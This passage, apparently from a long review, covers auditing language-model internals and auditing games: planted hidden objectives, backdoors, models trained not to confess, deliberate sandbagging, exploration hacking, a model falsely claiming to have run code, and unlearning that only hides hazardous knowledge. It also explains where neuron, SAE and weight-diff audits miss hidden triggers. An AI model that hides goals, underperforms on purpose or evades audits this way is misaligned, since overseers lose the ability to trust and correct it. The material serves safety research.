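Each neuron adds H times V, where V is a fixed vector stored in the weights and H is the neuron's activation on the current token. The neuron can therefore add more or less of V, but not a different vector. In Qwen and Llama models, H can also be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts V.

Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers with 12,288 neurons each, or 442,368 in total. If an auditor suspects that something lies along a direction b, they can trace the reading along b to the components that produced it, with no reconstruction error, because the reading is the sum of H(b·V) over all neurons in the earlier layers, plus similar terms for the attention heads and the embedding. Unlike an SAE's dictionary, a list of neurons includes those that stay at zero on every recorded text, because their vectors are in the weights whether or not they activate.

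Examining every neuron still leaves out part of the model. Each neuron in Qwen3-8B has three vectors of 4,096 entries, two for reading and one for writing, so the neurons account for about 5.4 billion of the model's roughly 8 billion weights. Most of the rest belong to the attention heads and the embeddings. An attention head is harder to list than a neuron because it can write any vector in a space that typically has 128 dimensions.

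### Pushing every neuron in one model

The *Neuron Persona Library* project made a complete pass over Qwen3-8B's neurons. It pushed each neuron alone, first up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?". Each push changed the activation h to

h ± α · r · V/‖V‖

where r is the activation's typical length at that layer and ‖V‖ is the length of the neuron's vector. The strength α started at 1.25. If the reply was incoherent, the project tried again with 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and kept the strongest coherent reply.

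The pass produced 884,736 final replies. In 34,220 of them, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, it called itself a smallpox virus when neuron 271 in layer 7 was pushed up. Another 35,074 replies were off topic. Claude Haiku 5.5 sorted the replies, and no person has checked its labels.

Pushing a neuron works whatever its activation was, so the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger. If one neuron switches on a hidden behaviour, pushing it may produce that behaviour. But the auditor will notice only if the behaviour shows in the reply, and a neuron that makes a model write insecure code may not affect how it answers "Who are you?". Repeating the pass with 1,000 prompts would take at least 885 million replies.

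The pushes are also much stronger than any the neuron is likely to produce on its own. At full strength, the added vector is longer than the activation, and if the two are perpendicular, it accounts for 61% of the squared length of the result. A strange reply therefore shows the effect of adding a large amount of one direction, which may differ from the neuron's ordinary role. Strong pushes also make the model unstable. About a third of the replies change when they are processed in a different batch, although 536 of 580 clear personas persisted across reruns in three batch layouts.

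The single-neuron pass could miss a behaviour that requires pushing two neurons at once. Qwen3-8B has about 98 billion pairs of neurons. Pushing each pair in all four combinations of up and down would take 442,367 times as many replies as the single-neuron pass, still with only one prompt. An auditor could test only the likely pairs, but choosing them would require knowing what the individual neurons do.

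### The case that individual neurons are readable

For several years most researchers thought that neurons were too confusing to study one at a time. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 Bricken and colleagues had people rate the neurons of a one-layer model on a scale of 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. That year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Automated tools then improved. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues released a description of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and reported that automated tests rated the descriptions about as highly as a human expert's.

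Arora and colleagues asked how many neurons it takes to explain one behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginnings of sentences, such as "The parents", where the next word could be "are" but not "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the highest-ranked ones, and fixed all others at their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, counting a neuron once for each token position where it mattered. Using SAE latents takes about the same number. Earlier comparisons favored SAEs partly because researchers used the entries of the MLP's output vector instead of the neurons' activations, which made the circuits about 100 times larger.

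This method can trace a suspected behaviour to a short list of neurons if the auditor has examples of it. To find behaviours that nobody suspects, an auditor would have to understand neurons in general.

Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. According to Cammarata, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts started with one concept and extended to others during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) also reports from the essay that layers restricted to very few neurons seemed to stay interpretable, and that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons.

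The percentages come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that they depend on how one counts weak activations and what one considers a single job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

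Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random ones with 95% accuracy. It could also guess the neuron's activation at each token, and replacing the strong activations with these guesses recovered 73% of the performance that could be recovered after switching the neuron off. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which may help an auditor look beyond the recorded data.

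*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons write as well as what activates them. Using the Jacobian lens to read each neuron's vector, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model when moved to other layers. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its automated description covers only what activates it and doesn't mention John, so an auditor relying on that description would have missed what the two cases have in common.

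Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. An auditor can therefore read a fact from the neurons if they know which one to look for, but would see only the related concepts when going through the list neuron by neuron.

### Larger models use more neurons per token

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The researchers calculated how many neurons each model must keep on each token to prevent its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In all four families of models without mixture-of-experts layers, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

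| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The counts in the table are about 70 to 1,400 times the 200 neurons in Arora's circuits because the tasks differ. A verb-agreement circuit explains only the choice between two forms of a verb, and the remaining neurons stay at their average activations. The 286,000 neurons have to support the whole prediction, on any text, with the others set to zero.

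inneratom-ai also disputes the figure of 92.2%. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched, the "shared" expert that processes every token. Including it, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are, because it sends them similar tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, and plans a separate test of Cammarata's 90% estimate.

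These counts are consistent with the finding that most neurons have a describable function, but they mean that an auditor has more to read in a larger model, both in total and for each token. Many neurons also remain that nobody understands. If 2% to 4% of the poles in Qwen3-8B were unreadable, as Cammarata estimated for Qwen3-32B, that would be about 18,000 to 35,000 poles, and a hidden switch might need only one of them.

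A switch could also be a rare second role of a neuron that has a good description. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated roles, and they describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role for tornadoes. They could find this role because tornadoes appear in ordinary text. A second role that responds only to a secret phrase would not activate on the texts used to write the description, and leaving it out would not lower the description's score.

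All of this evidence depends on the texts that researchers chose, so testingthewaters's objection about datasets applies to it. We also don't know whether the results hold for leading companies' models, whose designs aren't public. Cammarata reports similar findings in open models with up to trillions of parameters, so size alone probably isn't the obstacle.

### Why the connections are harder to read than the neurons

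A list of neurons shows little about how they work together. The weights contain this information, and an auditor can calculate the direct connection between any two neurons in different layers. If one neuron writes along V and a later one reads along K, their connection is the dot product K·V. Qwen3-8B has about 95 billion such pairs. Nearly all of these connections are nonzero, even if most serve no purpose, because random directions almost always overlap slightly.

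*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) defines interference weights as connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. It scores each connection in a one-layer transformer by how much it affects the output and whether it helps. Some large connections link components that are never active together on real text. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku also found many feature connections that went unused across millions of tokens.

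An auditor could remove most of the interference by discarding every connection that the model never uses on ordinary text. But the connection between a secret trigger and a hidden behaviour would also be strong in the weights and unused on ordinary text, so the auditor would discard it too. An auditor who kept all such connections would have far too many to investigate.

### Splitting the weights into parts

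Another approach is to divide the weights themselves into simpler parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires the parts to add up to the original network's weights, a property it calls faithfulness. It also requires the network to use as few parts as possible on any one input. Researchers had tried such methods mainly on toy models until Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a small language model. They write each weight matrix W as

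W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part uvᵀ takes the dot product of the incoming activation with v and outputs u scaled by the result, so v is a readout vector and u is a representation vector. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so the method can handle features in superposition. The remainder Δ is whatever the listed parts don't account for.

The parts and Δ always add up to the original weights, even if the method chose the parts badly, because Δ absorbs any difference. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and its error always add up to the original activation. The decomposition is useful only if the model can work without Δ, and without most of the parts on any given token.

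To train for this, Bushnaq and colleagues use a second network that rates the importance of each part at each token from 0 to 1. They remove the unimportant parts, wholly or partly, and penalise any change in the model's output. Removing them all at once would be too weak a test. If one part raises a token's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, even though each part affects it. They therefore try many combinations, some random and others chosen by an optimiser to change the output as much as possible.

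Their model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The method found about 10,000 parts in active use, of which the model needs 205 on an average token. With all the parts but without Δ, the loss rises from 2.71 to 2.72, a level the original model had reached after 82% of its training. With only the parts rated important at each token, the loss is 2.94, which the original model had reached after 12% of its training. Explaining each token with only those parts therefore leaves out much of what the model learned.

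The optimiser also found combinations of parts rated unimportant whose removal severely changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change as a KL divergence, which is zero if the model's predicted probabilities stay the same. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and 40 after 320. They argue that complete robustness is unnecessary because such combinations are extremely rare. An attacker who can choose only the model's input can't remove parts at will, so the test is stricter than a real attack. But it shows that the parts rated unimportant still contain computations that affect the output.

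The researchers count a part as in use only if its average importance exceeds one in a million, so they could leave out a rare capability. A part that is essential on one token in ten million and irrelevant on all others would fall below this threshold. It would still be in the sum, but nothing would distinguish it from unused weights.

Decomposition does have an advantage for attention, where an auditor can learn little from a list of heads. Bushnaq and colleagues found parts that have specific roles, such as copying information from the previous token, and that typically span several heads.

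### How far weight decomposition has scaled

Applying the same method to larger models has been difficult. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested it on one matrix in each of three models. A language model judge saw four texts on which a part was active and one on which another part was active, and had to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. With Bushnaq's method, the judge was right 37% of the time for GPT-2 Small, but only 22% for Qwen3-8B.

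Cao and colleagues' own method raised the Qwen figure to 57%. It learns the parts together with features of the activations, and ties each part to one feature. It also checks whether the active parts reproduce the output of the matrix they belong to, instead of measuring their effect on the model's final prediction. Removing the parts linked to a chosen feature had an effect 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as removing random parts did. With Bushnaq's method, the effect was no more concentrated than with random parts.

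This improvement has a drawback for auditing. Cao and colleagues' training loss requires the parts only to reproduce the matrix's output on the training text, not to add up to the matrix. A weight that matters only for a secret trigger could therefore be missing from the parts.

For Qwen3-8B, the researchers decomposed a single attention matrix in layer 17, using 36,864 parts. The largest model they decomposed in full was GPT-2 Small, which has 72 matrices and about 124 million parameters. That took 442,368 parts, which happens to equal the number of neurons in Qwen3-8B. The parts matched the known steps of a circuit that picks which of two names should complete a sentence. When the researchers deleted one pair of parts from the weights, the corresponding attention pattern mostly disappeared. Several other parts remain only partly understood, even in this well-studied circuit.

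### Comparing a model with an earlier version

An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can limit the search to what has changed. If W is a weight matrix in the earlier version and W′ is the same matrix now, the difference is ΔW = W′ − W. Developers usually train a finished model further on a smaller dataset, which is called fine-tuning, and everything this training added must come from such differences.

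Comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning can reveal a hidden switch even if the auditor doesn't know the trigger. Suppose fine-tuning changed one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix only to add a switch that reads along v and writes along u. Nearly 17 million entries may have changed, but the difference between the two versions of the matrix is uvᵀ. A singular value decomposition of that difference recovers the directions of both vectors, so the auditor has only two directions to interpret.

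OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, to improve its mathematics. ZhiW and colleagues (2026) showed in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that the edit pushes activations along a fixed direction, by an amount that depends linearly on the current activation. Astra had built this direction from pairs of texts with and without repetition, because Qwen tended to get stuck in loops. ZhiW and colleagues understood the edit well enough to improve it by training the vector that sets how hard it pushes. But they also knew how Astra had made the edit, which an auditor normally wouldn't.

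Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes many matrices along many directions, and most of these changes have nothing to do with a hidden behaviour. A small switch stands out only if it is larger than the incidental changes around it, much as a feature had to exceed the noise in a covariance matrix. Bushnaq et al. and Cao et al. both suggest decomposing the fine-tuning changes into interpretable parts, but leave this to future work.

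Neurons offer a more practical way to compare versions of a model today. Two independently trained models share only some of their neurons, but fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so each neuron can be compared directly with its earlier version. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) made this comparison in models that researchers had trained to misbehave. Some had backdoors, and others showed emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after training on narrow examples) or subliminal learning (picking up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output). The comparison identified neurons behind the trained behaviours and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Some of the methods worked from the weights.

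Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. An auditor can therefore still use descriptions written for the earlier version. But it also means a small change in the weights can activate a large existing capability, so the size of the change doesn't limit how much more the model can do afterward.

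An auditor can also run the same text through both versions and subtract the activations, much as Wu and Che did using other models as the reference. If the text lacks a backdoor's trigger, the activations may differ only in ways unrelated to the backdoor. The weight difference contains the backdoor whether or not the text includes the trigger, and an auditor who has recovered the backdoor's reading vector can search for inputs that activate it.

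None of these comparisons can find a capability that both versions share. Suppose a model learned a dangerous procedure during pretraining, and fine-tuning then taught it to refuse questions on the subject. The difference contains the refusal, which may alert the auditor, but not the procedure. Even training meant to delete knowledge often only hides it. If fine-tuning never covered the subject, the difference contains no trace of it.

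Comparing the model with a version from before pretraining doesn't help much, because the earlier weights are random and the difference includes everything the model has learned. A developer who saved versions during pretraining can compare each one with the next, but each difference still mixes everything the model learned in that period, and a capability may develop over many periods. An auditor can follow a single neuron through the saved versions, but first has to know which neuron to follow.

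## What have auditors found when goals or capabilities were hidden on purpose?

Every method of reading a model's internals misses something. Researchers use auditing games to measure how often an auditor would miss a dangerous goal or capability. In these games, one group trains a model to hide something and another group tries to find it. Auditors have found many planted goals, mostly by talking to the model and searching its training data. They did much worse at recognising models that underperformed on purpose, although a little further training recovered the hidden capabilities.

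### The 2025 audit for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it. The model exploited supposed biases in reward models and hid this, as did the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 described earlier. Three of the four teams detected the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

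Marks and colleagues got the model to leak some information by prompting it in unusual ways. When it wrote the user's next message instead of its own answer, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the biases. When it continued a third-person description of the assistant, 11.4% did. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, gave Llama 3.3 70B the same objective and found that both methods failed almost completely once they had trained the model to withstand questioning. A method that exposes an objective in one model may therefore miss it in another.

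In the replicated model, the researchers examined the 20 SAE latents that were most active at the start of the model's answers, and found one that responded wherever the model exploited a bias, even though the biases seem unrelated in conversation. It was active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, recommended a film or added needless decimals, and also on the training documents that described these biases. But in the original Llama it responds mainly to chemistry and technology, so an auditor who read only its description might have ignored it. The researchers had also chosen their prompts from the data that taught the model to exploit the biases, which an outside auditor may not have. They don't know whether the latent would have helped a team that didn't yet know what the model was hiding. Marks and colleagues' own SAE had a further advantage, because its training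 text included the documents about the biases.

The benefit of SAEs is hard to separate from the benefit of searching the training data. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent played the same game with chat, interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning instead of exact wording. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It often fixated on an early hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the search were key to its successes. In the later tests of natural language autoencoders, fewer than 3% of agents without access to the training data succeeded with SAEs and other existing tools. The two experiments used different agents, but the comparison suggests that SAE latents are much less useful when an auditor can't also search the training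 data.

The search was also unusually easy because the training data contained documents that described the biases outright. If a goal developed gradually from millions of ordinary examples, an auditor might find no document that mentions it.

### Success rates by tool

Testing one model with one objective can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it, and all were then trained not to confess. They found that before this last step, the models trained on conversations confessed in about 9% of tests and those trained on documents in about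 51%. The stronger of two methods for training the models not to confess lowered these rates to about 1% and 2%.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each tool. It could always chat with the model, and it ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
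| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a second model writing varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a second model writing varied prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without the second model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Adding a vector to the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

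None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. On the easiest models, which learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five tools that use internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. On the hardest models, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

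An SAE still made a large difference for one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose active latents included some for AI governance. It succeeded 14 times with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

No tool that uses internals helped with the model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle read activations from 50 generic prompts, which may not have triggered the behaviour. Having the model write user messages worked in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on some versions, because the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic and the agent then tried the same claim itself.

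In other cases the agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion or didn't follow it up. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE showed latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Extra evidence could also distract it. With summaries of automated conversations, it found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 attempts, compared with 60 when it relied on its own questions. The same kind of summaries did help it find that a model deferred to users who were wrong, in 41 of 64 attempts instead of 17. A more capable agent might use the same tools better, so these rates depend on the agent as well as the tools.

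Auditors do better when a model isn't trained to conceal its goal. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit on models that sabotage the company openly. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and didn't flag either of two benign models. Anthropic has also tried training models to report what they learned during fine-tuning, using a method called introspection adapters, which generalised to models fine-tuned in very different ways.

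### How auditors fared against deliberate underperformance

A model that withholds a capability is harder to recognise than one with a strange habit, because its answers may look like those of a weaker model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, with colleagues from FAR.AI and Anthropic, had auditors examine five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and probe activations, then another 80 in which they could also train the models. Throughout, they could compare the models with Llama 3.1 8B, which they knew to be benign.

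| Model | What it was | Auditors' confidence that it was sandbagging | Confidence after they could train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with odd habits of phrasing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a padded copy of Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 95% |

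The auditors judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, whereas coin tosses would have got two or three right. They probably overstated their confidence, because winning required at least 90% confidence on every sandbagging model. But they also ranked the models poorly. After the first phase, they wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed.

Reading transcripts had worked fairly well in a practice game with simpler models, where the auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. In the main game, they found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers and repeatedly suspected benign models. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts took nonsensical arithmetic and a score close to 50% as signs of deliberate failure. Yew was a copy of the auditors' small reference model with extra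 layers that did nothing. The auditors expected a model of Yew's size to do better, so they found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

Prompting didn't help the auditors detect sandbagging either. They tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses, hoping that only a sandbagging model would improve much. But benign models often improved as much as Cedar or more, and different models responded to different prompts.

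Linear probes gave the best evidence in the first phase. The auditors instructed each model to pretend to be honest or dishonest, then trained a probe to distinguish the two sets of activations. These probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, even though their training data contained no examples of sandbagging. Later analysis showed that the readings fell when the researchers unlocked Cedar's full ability. An auditor can therefore sometimes detect a hidden behaviour with a direction learned from a different kind of deception.

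The probes also responded to harmless habits. Baobab and Oak both overused double negatives, which raised the readings. The auditors could see the cause but couldn't correct for it. On Oak, the readings were no higher when the model was sandbagging than when it wasn't. Maple looked suspicious because the auditors had compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the difference disappeared when they used a larger, more varied set. The auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, though relying on them would have improved their judgments somewhat.

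After the game, the researchers tried published SAEs on Cedar and Oak. Some of the most active latents concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might have raised suspicion. But the refusal latent described in the first section stood out on test questions in the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B, so an auditor who took it as a sign of sandbagging would have accused a benign model. Another promising latent concerned possible errors in the assistant's information. It separated Cedar from the original model only after the researchers adjusted for a difference on ordinary conversations. The auditors could not have made this comparison because they had no access to the original model.

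Adding random noise to a sandbagging model's weights can also raise its score if the noise disrupts the cause of the underperformance. With the best amount of noise, scores averaged 1.09 times normal on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 times normal on other tasks. The gains were too inconsistent to show reliably whether an individual model was sandbagging.

### Recovering a capability without finding it

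Training worked better than any of these methods, as earlier experiments had suggested. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. Researchers could use the password to measure each model's true ability, then check whether another method recovered all of it. Those experiments and later ones by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a few examples was effective at recovering hidden ability.

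In the sandbagging game, the auditors needed only one correct answer to a test question, which came from a stronger model. They trained on it repeatedly and kept the version that scored best on the test. The model Cedar then scored higher than it had with its full ability unlocked, and it improved most on the tests where it had hidden the most ability. The auditors ran out of time to try this with another model, Oak, on hacking challenges, but when the researchers did so later, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

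A simplified model shows why the auditor doesn't need to know where the capability is. Suppose the model's score for a correct answer is g·c, where c is the strength of the answer it has worked out internally and g is a gate that the sandbagging holds at zero. The training loss is ½(1 − gc)², which is smallest when the score is 1. Each step of gradient descent changes the gate by

Δg = η·c·(1 − gc)

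where η is the step size. If c is 10 and η is 0.01, one step raises g from 0 to 0.1, and the score becomes 0.1 × 10 = 1. If the model barely has the capability, with c = 0.1, the same step raises g only to 0.001 and the score to 0.0001. Training would then have to build the capability itself, which usually takes far more examples.

Gradient descent makes this calculation for every weight in the model, so the auditor doesn't have to know which weights form the gate, what direction they read or which layer they are in. Training can reach a capability just as well in a direction that no SAE or probe covers, provided the auditor can supply correct answers that depend on that capability.

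The gate also explains why training on one example can restore performance on a whole test, since every question that passes through the same gate benefits. Training Cedar on one science question raised its score on hacking challenges by 17 points and on tic-tac-toe by 41. Oak underperformed only on hacking, and training it on a reasoning question raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its hacking. The auditors had trained Oak only on tasks other than hacking, so they became less suspicious of it and changed a correct judgment to a wrong one.

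### What training costs and when it fails

Training also improves benign models, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. Baobab gained 10 points on science questions, and the trusted Llama 3.1 8B gained 10 on a reasoning test. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and the demonstration contained a winning sequence of moves. A gain can also be larger than the ability a model was hiding. Oak gained about 35 points on hacking challenges after training, but only 13 when the researchers unlocked its full ability.

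Removing sandbagging is therefore easier than detecting it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* recommends this kind of training as a precaution, and developers measuring what a model can do may not need to know whether a low score was deliberate. They still need to detect sandbagging if they want to know whether the model can be trusted.

The auditor must be able to train the model and must have correct demonstrations of each task. Such demonstrations may not exist for open-ended research, and producing them for a dangerous skill may be hazardous. Fine-tuning on another model's answers can also disrupt a reasoning model's distinctive reasoning style. Training on a broader goal avoids some of these problems, but it worked poorly in the game. Earlier studies had recovered capabilities by training models not to refuse requests, but in the game that training lowered most scores.

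Reinforcement learning can work without demonstrations if there is a reliable way to score the model's answers, but it can reinforce a good answer only if the model produces one. If a model deliberately limits itself to one good answer in 100,000 tries on average, a training run with 10,000 answers has about a 90% chance of containing none. Researchers call this strategy exploration hacking. A model could also perform well whenever it recognises training and underperform elsewhere, which would leave little for training to change. The models in the game had learned a fixed habit and didn't reason about how to resist training, so they may have been easier to correct than a model with such a strategy.

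Researchers have since looked for better ways to tell whether training revealed a hidden behaviour or taught a new one. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a random fraction of the trainable weights change. They then divide the model's score for the behaviour by its score after training all the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer weights to show it widely.

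The first test used five pairs of small models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when told that nobody would review its answers, and the other never misbehaved. Ten kinds of prompting attack, with 100 answers from each model per attack, didn't reveal which model was which. Training 5% of the weights did reveal it for all five behaviours, without using the condition that triggered them. Neither model learned anything when too few weights were trained, and both learned the behaviour when too many were.

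The method also worked on behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't, which other researchers had found only through a very large search of prompts. With 5% of the weights trained, the model reached 64% of its full score for this behaviour. It reached 0% for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found.

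An auditor using this method has to name a behaviour and write examples of it, but doesn't need to know what triggers it. The examples don't have to match the planted behaviour exactly. Kane and colleagues distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B using examples of behaviours that were only related to the planted ones, though they had selected those seven for showing their planted behaviour clearly. The auditor also needs other models or behaviours for comparison, because some behaviours are easier to learn than others. Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

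### Knowledge that remains after unlearning

Developers sometimes try to delete hazardous knowledge with training called unlearning. If it works, an auditor who finds no trace of the knowledge is right that it is gone. If it only stops the model from answering, the model keeps a hidden capability that nobody intended.

In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap reported that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. They tested 23 models after unlearning on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活*, 2026). In the usual test, a model picks a letter from A to D, and some of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. By this measure, 14 of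 the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

A model might rank some answers correctly just because they sound plausible, so the experiments on internals add important evidence. In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. Two unlearning methods shifted the activations along one direction whenever the model saw a cybersecurity question. Removing only that shift raised the share of correct answers in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%.

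Some methods seem to disrupt the model's calculations when it encounters the subject. Others let the model work out the answer in its middle layers, then suppress that answer near the output. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test were among the disruptive ones, so a score near 25% was not good evidence that the knowledge had been removed. An auditor needs access to the model from before unlearning to reset neurons this way.

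Training had already given evidence of hidden knowledge. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to delete, then tested them on others that couldn't be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on these other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Learning the first set shouldn't have restored the others if unlearning had deleted them. In terms of the simplified model, one gate had been blocking many facts, and training on a few of them reopened it.

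*Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) cites several more studies in which such knowledge returned after fine-tuning on related data, or after rounding the weights to lower precision. Hughes's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a Microsoft study in which models seemed to have forgotten information on standard tests, but researchers recovered it by rewording the questions and using strategic prompts. This worked in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

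*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes such results as erasure rather than concealment. It counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it while the weights stay the same. By that definition, two widely used methods called RMU and NPO erase knowledge, and a tool that reads the model's internals detects no more of it than of facts the model never knew. Light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge, as the paper acknowledges. But Shone and Dunlap found that, after NPO and other methods, answers still appeared in the model's middle layers and were suppressed before the output. The experiments differ in other ways, but comparing them suggests that one way of reading a model's internals can miss an answer that another finds in the same kind of model.

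For an auditor worried about misuse, the definition matters less than how much effort recovery takes, because anyone who can download a model's weights can also fine-tune it. *DETER* (2026) notes that the effect of removing hazardous documents before pretraining lasts substantially longer than that of unlearning afterwards. It also finds that suppressing the subject during pretraining, in addition to removing the documents, makes it even harder to teach the model the subject later. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving the knowledge into parts of the model that developers can delete completely.

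### What planted cases can prove

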